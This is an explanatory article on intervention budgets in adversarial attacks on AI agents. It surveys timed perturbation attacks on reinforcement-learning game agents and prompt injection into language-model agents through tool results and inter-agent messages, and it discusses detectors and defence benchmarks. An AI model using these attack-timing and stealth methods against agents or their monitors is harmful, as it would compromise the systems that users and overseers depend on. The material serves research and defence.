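# Intervention budgets in adversarial attacks on AI agents

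## What an intervention budget is

An intervention budget is a limit on how many times an attacker may interfere with an AI agent during one attempt at a task. An agent is a program that works in steps. At each step, it takes in information, including the results of its earlier actions, and chooses what to do next. An attacker who can tamper with what the agent sees, or with what other programs send it, could in principle do so at every step. Many researchers assume that the attacker will tamper only a few times, usually on the grounds that more tampering increases the chance of getting caught.

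### Agents, runs and places to attack

The idea developed in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards that follow its actions. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) define the agent's policy as a mapping from states of its environment to actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. A run, which reinforcement-learning papers call an episode, is one complete attempt at the task. The victim is the agent or team of agents under attack. In the simplest version, the attacker wants the victim's total reward to be low.

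A language-model agent goes through a similar loop in text. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it, the model receives a task and a set of tools, writes out a thought, calls a tool such as a search engine or an email reader, and reads the output, called a tool result, before writing the next thought. All of this text forms one continuous sequence, and only formatting markers separate the user's request from a tool result such as a stranger's email. An instruction hidden in the email can therefore steer the agent.

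An attacker can intervene at several points in this loop. Schott and colleagues distinguish changes to the agent's observations, to its actions, and to the environment itself. The first two are easy to implement because the attacker only has to alter numbers as they pass between the agent and the environment. Attacks on language-model agents usually target tool results and, where several agents work together, the messages between them. Those messages typically carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them (*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), so a malicious instruction can pass for an ordinary task from another agent.

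One intervention is one change to one observation, action, message or tool result. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a work on defending agents against attacks that waste their resources, describes an attack in which the attacker intercepts a tool call so that the tool never runs. The agent instead receives a fake timeout error with advice to try again. Each fake error is one intervention, and the experiments use one to four per task.

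The count includes only the attacker's actions, though the damage may spread much further. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) uses recorded runs in which a single poisoned tool result is followed by a series of steps that serve the attacker. The poisoned result counts as one intervention, however many steps it corrupts.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is any automatic or human check meant to distinguish an attacked run, or an altered item within it, from a normal one. Some detectors check one item at a time, such as a tool result, a message or a proposed action. They can stop an attack before it does harm, but they may miss a pattern that is visible only across several steps.

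Other detectors judge the run as a whole, and their accuracy depends heavily on how they combine the steps. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports a failed first attempt that represented each step as a vector of numbers and averaged the vectors over the run. Averaging diluted the few odd steps until a faulty run looked like a valid one, and the detectors stayed below 0.70 on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. If an attacker alters three steps out of twenty, the seventeen untouched ones dominate the average. Pinjari and Saint-Germain keep the steps in order and label each one, and their detector reaches an F1 of 0.983 on synthetic runs of three to eleven steps. It works from a log, so it cannot block an action by itself. The system in *TrajAD* (2026) instead checks a run while it unfolds. It halts at a faulty step, goes back to the one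 before and lets the agent try again.

A false alarm is a warning when there is no attack. Statisticians call it a type I error, and a missed attack a type II error. A detector that flags every run misses no attacks, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate also depends on which innocent runs one tests. Pinjari and Saint-Germain find a rate of 2.9% on legitimate runs that look suspicious. They also count it as a false alarm if the detector flags a run in which the agent saw the malicious instruction and ignored it (their detector flagged none of 218). Someone trying to find out whether an attacker is present would want those runs flagged.

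### The definition, and four limits that resemble it

For a run of $T$ steps, let $b_t = 1$ if the attacker intervenes at step $t$ and $b_t = 0$ otherwise. An intervention budget $B$ is the constraint

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t \le B, \qquad b_t \in \{0,1\}.$$

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) limits the number of steps at which an attacker can interfere with a game-playing agent. *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows three altered tool results per run of a team of language-model agents. The attacker must choose which steps to attack, which is called the when-to-attack problem, and must separately choose what to change at those steps. The budget does not restrict the second choice.

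An attack rate is the share of steps at which the attacker intervenes. Unlike a fixed budget, a fixed rate allows more interventions in longer runs. A budget of three interventions covers 15% of a 20-step run but only 1.5% of a 200-step run, whereas a rate of 15% would allow thirty interventions in the longer run. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) uses a crude rate-based attack as a baseline. It corrupts the reward at each training step with a fixed probability, which sets the average rate, but the exact number of interventions varies by chance.

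Limiting the size of interventions does not necessarily make them rare. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compares two attackers who alter an agent's actions. The first has a cap on the size of each change and can make one at every step. The second has a cap on the total size of its changes over a stretch of the run. It can also act at every step if the changes are small, or keep most of its allowance for one large change. For text, the equivalent of a cap on total size is a limit on the number of characters edited per run, as in *SABER* (2026), an attack on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions.

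Finally, a budget can limit how unusual the attacked run looks. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer et al., 2022) caps the KL divergence (a measure of how different two probability distributions are) between what the victim experiences with and without the attack. Under this cap, the attacker may alter any number of observations as long as the results stay statistically close to normal. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) also uses an information-theoretic measure of stealth, for attacks on actions.

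| Limit | Written as | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention budget | $\sum_t b_t \le B$ | The size of each change | Lin and colleagues |
| Attack rate | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t b_t \le r$ | The number of changes, if runs can be long | Random baseline of Xu and colleagues, on average |
| Size limit | $\lVert \delta_t \rVert \le c$ at every step | The number of changes | First attacker of Lee and colleagues |
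| Limit on total size | $\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert \le C$ | How the attacker spreads the total | Second attacker of Lee and colleagues |
| Statistical limit | KL divergence from normal runs $\le \epsilon$ | Both number and size | Franzmeyer and colleagues |

(Here $\delta_t$ is the change at step $t$, and the double bars measure its size.)

*Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lei and Zhu, 2022), which studies attacks on agents that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks, draws a coarser distinction. A volume constraint limits how much data the attacker may alter, and a magnitude constraint limits how large each change may be. The paper's attacks happen during training, so its volume constraint applies to training data, but an intervention budget can be understood the same way, as a volume constraint on a single run. An attacker can face both constraints at once. Xu and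 colleagues, for example, track the number of corrupted training steps and the largest change at any step, and in their experiments also the total change per episode.

Readers have to check which of these a paper means, because papers use the same symbol for different quantities. $B$ is a total size in Lee and colleagues but the largest single change in Xu and colleagues. In *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for language models that use tools, "attacker budget" covers both the number of edited characters and the maximum number of iterations. Attack success in that benchmark fell to 50% when the inserted text grew to 700 characters, apparently because the extra text acted as noise.

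### Three changes in twenty tool calls

Suppose a language-model agent makes 20 tool calls in a run and the attacker has $B = 3$. The attacker can leave everything alone (one way), alter one result (20 ways), alter two (190 ways) or alter three (1,140 ways). That makes

$$1 + 20 + 190 + 1{,}140 = 1{,}351$$

possible sets of steps. Without the limit, each of the 20 results is either altered or not, and there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sets, about 776 times as many. The gap widens quickly. With 40 calls the budgeted attacker has 10,701 options and the unlimited one has more than a trillion.

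An attacker who could replay the same run could try all 1,351 sets one by one, leaving aside the choice of what to write in each altered result. In a live run, the attacker has only one chance to alter each result and must decide before the agent makes its next call. If they use their last intervention early, they can't act on a better opportunity later, but any intervention left unused at the end is wasted.

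*Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for a stream of $n$ items, of which the attacker may attack at most $k$. It shows that the problem matches the $k$-secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants to hire the best $k$. A simple method is to attack none of the items in the first part of the stream while listing the $k$ most valuable, and then to attack later items that are worth more than the least valuable item on the list. For $k = 3$ and a long stream, the paper's version of this method achieves on average at least about 46% of the value the attacker could get by seeing the whole stream before choosing.

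An agent's run is more complicated than a queue of candidates. Tool results don't arrive in random order, and an altered result changes what the agent does next, so the attacker's early choices affect later opportunities. The number of calls may not be fixed either. For instance, a fake timeout error is meant to make the agent call the tool again.

In some settings, though, the best timing can be calculated exactly. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who jams the radio link between a sensor and a remote computer that tracks a physical system. Each packet that gets through resets the computer's error to its normal low level, and each lost packet lets the error grow. If the attacker can jam only $n$ of $T$ time slots and wants the error to be as large as possible at the end, the best plan is to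 jam the last $n$. With 20 slots and three jams, those are slots 18, 19 and 20. No such exact rule holds for an agent doing research on the web, where an early false result might mislead the agent in every later step or might be corrected by the next search.

### Four reasons for assuming a budget

Lin and colleagues and Yan and colleagues put avoiding detection first among the reasons for limiting interventions. If each altered item had an independent one-in-ten chance of being discovered, an attacker would get three items past the detector 73% of the time but twenty only 12% of the time. Real risks need not be independent or equal, and the claim that fewer alterations are harder to detect has to be tested with a detector.

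A second reason for a budget is that each intervention uses up a limited resource, or that the attacker has only occasional access. The jammer of Qin and colleagues has a fixed supply of energy, and the number of jams is that supply divided by the power of each jam, rounded down. With 12 units of energy, the attacker can jam three times at power 4 or six times at power 2. The choice of slots is again written as a string of zeros and ones, but this budget has nothing to do with hiding. Research on jamming sometimes explicitly separates limits on frequency from limits for stealth. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attacks Against Status Updating* (2024) describes earlier work that limits how often the attacker blocks the channel, and then adds a separate stealth constraint on the proportion of dropped packets.

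Budgets also make experiments fair. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests six defence conditions, including one with no defence, on two small language models. The attacker controls only untrusted content, and each attacked task contains one intervention in what the model observes: an instruction appended to a document, a record belonging to another customer, or a tool result that names a forbidden action. Alpay and Alpay argue that comparing defences would be meaningless if one faced a stronger attack than another. The fixed budget also lets them trace each violation to the channel that caused it. Each attacked task has a harmless counterpart that shows what the model would have done without the attack.

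With no defence, 37.5% of the attacks succeeded. A filter that replaces suspicious lines reduced this to 4.2%, and a combination of defences reduced it to zero. Putting markers around the untrusted text and stating that it was only data gave 43.8%, which is nominally worse than no defence. That difference is weak evidence, because it amounts to 21 successes against 18, with 48 attacked executions in each condition. The larger differences are more convincing, but they were measured against attackers who had one attempt at a known place. Alpay and Alpay did not evaluate attackers who adapt over several turns. The limit of one attempt is a design choice in this benchmark and does not estimate how often a real attacker would strike.

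The last reason for setting a budget is to keep the problem interesting. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's capabilities, and a budget is a limit on capability. Li and colleagues remark that without such a limit, it would be no surprise that an all-powerful attacker can wreck the system. If an agent fails when an attacker may rewrite everything it reads, we mostly learn that agents need true information, but if it fails after two or three changes, we learn more specifically where it is fragile.

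In practice, researchers combine these reasons. Lee and colleagues say in a footnote that the budget may represent the energy needed to influence a motor or how imperceptible the attack is. Mladenovic and colleagues lead with the risk of detection and add that attacking every item may take too much computing. Xu and colleagues list stealth among the conditions for a practically feasible attack, alongside limits on memory and computing power. Even Lin and colleagues give a second reason, that rewards are rare in many tasks, so an attacker need not attack at most steps. Yan and colleagues note that their limit helps avoid detection and also forces the attacker to identify the most critical weaknesses, which is close to wanting an interesting problem.

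This doesn't make the experiments wrong, but it affects what a defender can conclude from them. A jammer's battery runs down with every use, but an attacker who has taken over a search service can alter a fourth result with almost no extra effort. If they stop at three, it is probably because they expect someone to notice. When nobody is checking, a defender has little reason to assume that the attacker's interventions are limited.

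## Attacking selected steps instead of every step (2017)

The earliest attacks on trained game-playing agents had no intervention budget. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered every frame their victims saw. The victims were trained with three algorithms (DQN, A3C and TRPO) to play four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). A DQN agent estimates how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. A3C and TRPO agents learn a probability for each action directly.

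To alter a frame, Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a cheap technique from research on image classifiers. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering its brightness would make the agent's favourite action less likely, and then shifts the pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

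Here $x$ is the frame, $\theta$ is the agent's parameters, $y$ is the agent's weighting of its possible actions, and $J$ is a loss that grows as the highest-weighted action loses probability. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.001$ in many cases cut the agent's score by half or more. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so nobody watching the screen would see a difference.

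In other tests, Huang and colleagues capped the total change to a frame, which let the attacker change a few pixels by a lot. Against one Pong agent, the best use of this allowance was to draw a fake ball below the real one. They call the allowance the adversary's budget, but it applies to each frame separately, and they set no limit on the number of frames attacked.

### Every tenth frame, or only the promising ones

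Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, looked for ways to attack fewer frames. They reasoned that an attack is easier to perform if the attacker has to inject changes less often. They attacked an A3C agent playing Pong, again using FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.001$.

Altering only every tenth frame was not particularly effective. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. Reuse cuts the computation by nine tenths, but the attacker still alters every frame. A perturbation evidently still works several frames later, so altering only every tenth frame is probably weak because the agent gets nine unaltered frames in which to correct a bad move.

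Kos and Song then chose which frames to attack using the agent's own value function, which is its running estimate of the reward still to come. The attacker computed this value from the unaltered frame and intervened only when it was above 1.4, on the theory that the agent was then close to scoring. This took about 120 interventions per run, against 125 for the fixed schedule, and did far more damage. Because the counts nearly match, the difference must come mostly from timing. This is the cleanest evidence from 2017 that timing matters, though it covers only one game and one training algorithm.

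Fixed schedules are still in use. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, includes attacks on every $n$th frame to represent an adversary with limited computing power, bandwidth or access to sensors. But *ANNIE* (2025), a paper on attacking robots, points out that a regular schedule creates a predictable pattern that a detector can easily pick up.

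The value function is also an imperfect guide, because it measures how well the agent is doing rather than how much its next action matters. Suppose a Pong agent has just hit a shot that its opponent can't reach. The value is high because the agent is almost certain to score, but for the next few moments it makes no difference where the agent moves its paddle. An attacker who intervenes whenever the value is high would waste interventions on those frames.

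### The optimisation problem of Lin and colleagues

Lin and colleagues address this by looking at how much the agent cares which action it takes. They begin with the exact problem. Let a run have $L$ steps, let $s_t$ be the observation at step $t$, and let $\delta_t$ be the change the attacker would make to it. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R_1(\bar{s}_1,\dots,\bar{s}_L)$$

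$$\text{subject to}\quad \bar{s}_t = s_t + b_t\delta_t,\qquad b_t \in \{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{t} b_t \le \Gamma.$$

$R_1$ is the agent's expected total reward from the first step on, and $\bar{s}_t$ is what the agent actually sees. Lin and colleagues write the intervention budget $B$ as $\Gamma$ and assume that it is much smaller than $L$.

Solving this exactly is impractical for all but very short runs. The attacker must decide whether to intervene at each step and also choose each $\delta_t$, an image with thousands of continuously adjustable numbers. There are 1,351 ways to choose up to three steps out of twenty, and more than $10^{242}$ ways to choose 250 out of 1,000. Because each intervention can change every later frame, the attacker can't score each step separately and add up the results. They would have to play out the rest of the game for every plan.

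Lin and colleagues use a simple rule to decide when to attack, and only then work out what to change.

### The preference-gap rule

The rule compares the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions. For an A3C agent with policy $\pi$, the gap is

$$c(s_t) = \max_{a}\pi(s_t,a) - \min_{a}\pi(s_t,a),$$

and the attacker intervenes exactly when $c(s_t) \ge \beta$, where $\beta$ is a threshold chosen beforehand. If a well-trained agent gives all actions about the same probability, any of them will do, and there's little point in interfering. If it strongly favours one action, the choice probably matters.

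Take two moments in Pong, with invented probabilities and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Position of the ball | Up | Stay | Down | Gap | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the agent's paddle | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Far from the agent's paddle | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.04 | No |

Lin and colleagues use two moments in Pong to show why the timing of an attack matters. At step 84 of a run, the ball was close and the agent had to move up at once. A small perturbation turned its "up" into "down", and it missed the ball and lost the point. At step 25, the ball was far away, so the agent could move down and still have plenty of time to come back. A perturbation at that step had no effect on the reward.

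Once the rule picks a step, the attacker looks for a small change to the frame that makes the agent take its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues use an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner for this, which is slower than FGSM but can target a particular wrong action. Because the attacker wants to force the least preferred action, the rule measures the gap between the most and least preferred actions and ignores the others. If two actions are equally good and the third is disastrous, the agent may split its probability evenly between the good ones and look undecided, but an attacker who can force the third action should still attack.

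In games with many actions, the gap becomes a cruder measure. The smallest of $n$ probabilities can't exceed $1/n$, so in Atari games with 18 actions, the gap is always within about 0.06 of the top action's probability. The rule then amounts to attacking whenever the agent is confident.

### Turning Q-values into probabilities

A DQN agent has no action probabilities. For each action it computes a Q-value, which is the total future reward it expects if it takes that action now and plays optimally afterwards (with later rewards counting for less), and it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Huang and colleagues had already run into a version of this problem. FGSM needs to know how the output shifts when a pixel changes slightly, and for an agent that simply picks the maximum, the output almost never shifts. They used the softmax function to turn the Q-values into something like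 probabilities, and Lin and colleagues do the same for the preference gap:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s_t,a)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(s_t,a_k)/T}}$$

The gap is then the largest $p(a)$ minus the smallest. Here $T$ is a temperature, not the length of a run. A low temperature exaggerates differences between actions. Both papers set $T$ to 1.

These probabilities are artificial, and their size depends on the units of the reward. If the Q-values for three actions are 15.2, 15.1 and 14.9, the softmax with $T = 1$ gives 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, a gap of 0.10. If every reward in the game were multiplied by ten, the Q-values would become 152, 151 and 149. The agent would behave exactly as before, but the probabilities would become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, a gap of 0.67. An attacker with $\beta = 0.5$ would attack only the agent with the rescaled rewards.

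In practice, an agent's action values can be large but differ only slightly from each other. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that for an agent trained on Seaquest with a variant of DQN, the values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. Lin and colleagues use the gap between the best and worst actions, which may be much larger. Still, the same $\beta$ can have very different effects on a DQN and an A3C agent, or on two DQN agents playing different games, so the attacker has to tune it for each.

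### A quarter of the steps

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on five Atari games (Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command), with DQN and A3C agents for each. They varied $\beta$ to change the attack rate and plotted the agent's reward against that rate. On average, the attacker needed to alter 25% of the frames to lower the reward as much as altering every frame did.

DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, though not in Pong. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally plays Atari better, but a comparison of two algorithms is weak evidence for this. Huang and colleagues also found DQN agents more susceptible, but in their results Pong was one of the games where the difference was most pronounced.

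Attacking a quarter of the steps takes far fewer interventions than attacking every step, but the number is still large. Kos and Song's fixed schedule of one intervention every ten frames came to 125 per run, so their Pong runs lasted about 1,250 frames. Attacking a quarter of the steps in a run that long would take over 300 interventions. This experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that an attacker could succeed with only two or three chances.

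The figure also comes from searching over thresholds after the fact. An attacker in a live run has to fix $\beta$ in advance, and would do as well only after practising on the same agent or a similar one.

More importantly, Lin and colleagues compare their rule with constant attack, not with an attack on a random quarter of the steps. Many of the frames in a constant attack may be redundant, in which case any reasonable sample would work as well, though Kos and Song's result is evidence against this, at least in Pong at one frame in ten. *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) later made the comparison more directly on three simulated control tasks, using the preference-gap rule with $\beta = 0.3$. The rule lowered scores more than random timing did in all three. A DQN agent controlling a robot arm scored 30.2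 without an attack, 22.8 when the attacker chose steps at random and 5.2 under the rule. For an agent that collects bananas the scores were 12.1, 10.8 and 6.9, and for a toy car 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. But Yang and colleagues limited the random attacker to 40 interventions per run and did not report how many the rule used, so some of the difference may come from the number of interventions rather than their timing.

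*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested the timed attack on agents playing Breakout, a game outside the original five, with less favourable results. The DQN agent averaged 356 points without an attack, 34 under constant FGSM and 58 under the timed attack, so constant FGSM cut its score by 90% and the timed attack by 84%. Constant attack also did more damage to agents trained with three other algorithms, though the difference was much smaller for one of them. He and colleagues attribute the timed attack's weaker results to the difficulty of finding the critical states.

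### Steering the agent to a chosen state

The same paper by Lin and colleagues describes a second attack, the enchanting attack. It aims to lead the agent to a particular state, such as a self-driving car hitting a particular obstacle, and not just to lower the reward.

The attacker first trains a model that predicts future video frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions. They sample 2,000 possible action sequences, keep the 400 whose predicted endings are closest to the target, and sample again from sequences like those, repeating this for several rounds to get a plan. They then alter the current frame so that the agent takes the plan's first action, observe the result, and plan again from there.

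Lin and colleagues chose the targets by saving the game, playing random actions and recording where they led. The attack brought the agent to the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the frame predictions less accurate.

Unlike the timed attack, this attack needs an intervention at every step on the way to the target, up to 40 in a row. It shows that an attacker can plan over several steps, and a planner could in principle also work out which interventions to skip.

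### No hard cap, and a lot of inside knowledge

The rule that replaces the optimisation problem drops its budget. The attacker sets $\beta$ but doesn't fix the number of interventions. In Pong, a long rally brings the ball to the agent's paddle more often and so triggers more attacks, while a successful attack ends the rally and changes how many opportunities follow. An agent that is always confident would be attacked at every step. Lin and colleagues say only that $\beta$ controls how often the attack happens and "is related to" $\Gamma$. Their experiments measure an average attack rate and never enforce an intervention budget.

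*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) adds a cap to a similar rule. The agents learned by imitating recorded behaviour, and the attacker planted a hidden trigger during training. The attacker shows the trigger whenever the entropy of the action probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) falls below a threshold and the agent isn't already about to take the action the attacker wants. The attacker stops after $B$ interventions, so the budget is used up on the first $B$ steps that qualify, even if much better ones come later.

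Another weakness is that the rule uses the agent's confidence as a proxy for the harm an attack would do. An agent can strongly prefer one action even when all of them would lead to the same score. A badly trained agent can also be confident and wrong, so forcing it to do something else might even help it. Sun and colleagues later used a more direct method, which predicts the damage of each possible attack, and compared it with this rule.

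The attacker also needs a lot of access. To compute the gap, they must see every observation before the agent does and run the agent's own network on it. They must do this even at the 75% of steps where they don't intervene, so a limit on interventions doesn't reduce how much they have to observe. They also use the network's parameters to find a change that forces the agent to take its least preferred action.

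An outsider could train a substitute agent on the same game and design the attack on that. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made for one agent often work on another, though less well, even when a different algorithm trained it. Timing might carry over better than the perturbations do, since any good Pong player has to react when the ball is close. In He and colleagues' Breakout tests, switching to a substitute weakened the timed attack only slightly, raising the DQN agent's score from 58 to 68. It weakened constant FGSM much more, raising the score from 34 to 118, so the attack with fewer interventions now did more harm. If He and colleagues kept the original way of crafting the perturbations, the timed attack may have held up better because it aims at a specific bad action, whereas FGSM only pushes the agent away from its best one. In that case, the comparison is weak evidence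 about timing.

### The argument from detection

Lin and colleagues write that an adversary who alters every frame is "more likely to be detected", but they don't run a detector. At the time, they knew of no defences they could have tried for the kind of agent they attacked.

Whether attacking fewer frames makes an attack harder to detect depends on what the detector looks at. In the strongest tests by Huang and colleagues, people can't see the changes even when every frame is altered, so altering fewer frames doesn't hide them any better from a human watching the screen. That person might well notice the agent missing easy balls, but if the timed attack reduces the agent's reward as much as the constant one, its play will look about as bad.

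A few months after the timed attack, three of the six researchers behind it and a new colleague built an automatic detector, described in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017). The detector predicts each frame from earlier ones and raises an alarm if the agent's action probabilities for the predicted frame differ too much from those for the frame the agent actually received. The researchers measured its accuracy against an attacker who struck at a random half of the steps, but did not test it against the timed attack.

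Each timed intervention may be easier for a detector of this kind to spot. If the attack swaps the probabilities of "up" and "down" in the two Pong moments described earlier, the probabilities change by a total of 1.82, out of a possible 2, when the ball is near, and by 0.08 when it is far away. The preference-gap rule selects the steps where the agent's choice is clearest, which are also the steps where a reversal stands out most. Fewer interventions give the detector fewer chances, but each may be a better one, and the 2017 experiments don't show which effect is larger.

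## How few steps are enough (2019–2020)

The 2017 attacks still needed a hundred or more interventions to ruin a game of Pong. Two later papers cut this to fewer than ten. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun et al., 2019) took away most of the attacker's advantages to test how little would still work. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2020) left the attacker as powerful as before and had them simulate each intervention before making it.

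### A few pixels and no inside knowledge

Qu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only show the victim's network a frame and read the probability it gives each action. Without the network's parameters, the attacker can't compute the gradients that FGSM needs, so they search by trial and error. They can also change only one to ten pixels in an 84-by-84 frame.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidates by keeping the best ones, combining them and adding random changes. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions and new brightness values. To score a candidate, the attacker shows the victim the altered frame and computes

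$$\max_{j \ne o} p'_j - p'_o$$

where $o$ is the action the victim would have taken on the true frame and $p'$ stands for its action probabilities on the altered one. A score above zero means that some other action has overtaken the original, so the victim will do something different. The search stops there, or after 400 queries. Neighbouring frames look alike, so Qu and colleagues also tried starting the search from the last change that had worked. This was much faster, and sometimes the old change fooled the victim again with no further search.

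Even this attacker must see each frame before the victim does and get the exact probabilities. An attacker who could see only the victim's actions would have much less information.

### Attacking when entropy is low

To choose frames, Qu and colleagues use the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how undecided the victim is. For a game with $m$ actions,

$$\zeta_t = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i}{\log m}.$$

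Dividing by $\log m$ puts games with different numbers of actions on the same scale. The value is 0 when the victim gives one action all the probability and 1 when it gives every action the same probability. The attacker intervenes when the normalized entropy $\zeta_t$ falls below a threshold.

The idea is close to the preference-gap rule of Lin and colleagues, since both use the victim's confidence as a sign that the step matters. In the two Pong moments used earlier to illustrate that rule, the entropy is 0.27 when the ball is near the paddle and almost exactly 1 when it is far away, so both rules pick the moment when the ball is near.

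The two measures can disagree because the gap depends only on the most and least preferred actions, while entropy depends on all of them. Suppose a victim gives its three actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 at one step, and 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17 at another. The gap is 0.49 both times. The entropy is 0.68 at the first step and 0.80 at the second, so an attacker who strikes only when entropy is below 0.7 would strike only at the first. That could well be a mistake for Qu and colleagues' attacker, because their search accepts any change of action, and the easiest change at the first step is from one good action to another that is about as good. Lin and colleagues' attacker would do real damage there, because it forces the least preferred action.

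For DQN agents, the attacker must turn Q-values into probabilities, and the entropy then depends on the reward's units, as the preference gap does. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN agents seemed to resist the attack until the threshold was close to 1. Qu and colleagues infer that the conversion caused this, because it left far fewer frames below any given threshold. The result therefore doesn't show that DQN agents are harder to fool.

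### Six frames of Breakout

Qu and colleagues tested six Atari games (Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider). For each game, they used ready-made agents from a public collection, trained with four algorithms: DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR. The last three learn action probabilities directly.

They first set the entropy threshold at the average over all frames and varied the number of pixels they changed. In most of the games, changing four pixels or fewer almost completely ruined the agent's play. Changing two pixels lowered the DQN agent's score in Qbert from 10,000 to 0. In Breakout, changing a single pixel per attacked frame cut the score by more than half for all four algorithms.

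Then they lowered the threshold to see how few frames they could attack. With one pixel changed per attacked frame, the Breakout DQN agent's score fell from 224 to 13.7 after six interventions on average. Runs averaged 535 frames, so the attacker altered about 1% of the frames. The PPO agent's score also dropped sharply, but only after 27 interventions.

The rules of Breakout help explain the low number. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks and loses one of five lives whenever the ball gets past, so six interventions are about one per life. An attacker who intervenes at the right moment to make the paddle miss doesn't have to do anything else until the next ball. Losing lives also ends the game sooner, and Qu and colleagues found in all six games that runs got shorter as they attacked more frames. Because a successful attack reduces the total number of frames, the count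 of six interventions is easier to interpret than a percentage.

It is also the most favourable result they highlight from 24 combinations of game and algorithm, and they found it by trying many thresholds. They did not compare choosing frames by entropy with choosing the same number at random, so the experiment shows that six well-placed changes can be enough but not how much the entropy rule helped.

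### Trying out each attack in advance

Entropy and the preference gap both use the victim's confidence as a proxy for the importance of a step. In their critical point attack, Sun and colleagues instead estimate directly what would happen if the attacker intervened.

The attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They also need a formula $D(s)$ that measures the victim's danger at state $s$. For a car, $D$ can be the distance from the centre of the road. For Pong and Breakout, Sun and colleagues multiply the distance between paddle and ball by the probability that the ball is heading for the victim's side.

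At each step $t$ of the run, the attacker then does the following:

1. Predict the next $M$ steps with the victim left alone, and compute the danger at the end, $D(s_{t+M})$.
2. Choose a sequence of $N$ wrong actions, with $N \le M$. Predict the same $M$ steps again, with the wrong actions in the first $N$ and the victim back in control for the rest. Compute the danger $D(s'_{t+M})$.
3. Repeat this for every possible sequence of $N$ actions.
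4. Attack if some sequence gives $|D(s'_{t+M}) - D(s_{t+M})| > \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a threshold. Otherwise do nothing and start again at the next step.

The steps between $N$ and $M$ matter because they give the simulated victim time to recover. If the victim would immediately correct a wrong action, that action has little effect by step $t+M$, so the attacker skips it.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with TORCS, a car-racing simulator, using $N = 1$ and $M = 3$. At step 36, the attacker predicts where the car will be at step 39, then tries out 200 steering angles, from full left to full right, in place of the agent's choice. None of them would take the car far from its normal course, so the attacker does not intervene at step 36. At step 64, one of the angles would put the car dangerously far from the centre by step 67, so the attacker alters what the agent observes to make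 it steer at that angle. The agent sees the true road again from step 65 on, but by then it is usually too late to avoid a collision or a loss of control.

The threshold has to suit the task. If it is too low, the attacker acts on changes that do little harm, and if it is too high, they may never act. Over 2,000 runs in TORCS, a threshold of about 0.82 did the most damage. In Pong, any value from 9 to 56 worked well, and in Breakout any from 23 to 43.

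Sun and colleagues predicted the effect of every steering angle at every step of one recorded drive, then carried out the attacks in the simulator. Their predictions identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the attacks were harmless, because if most were, a model that always predicted "safe" would also score well.

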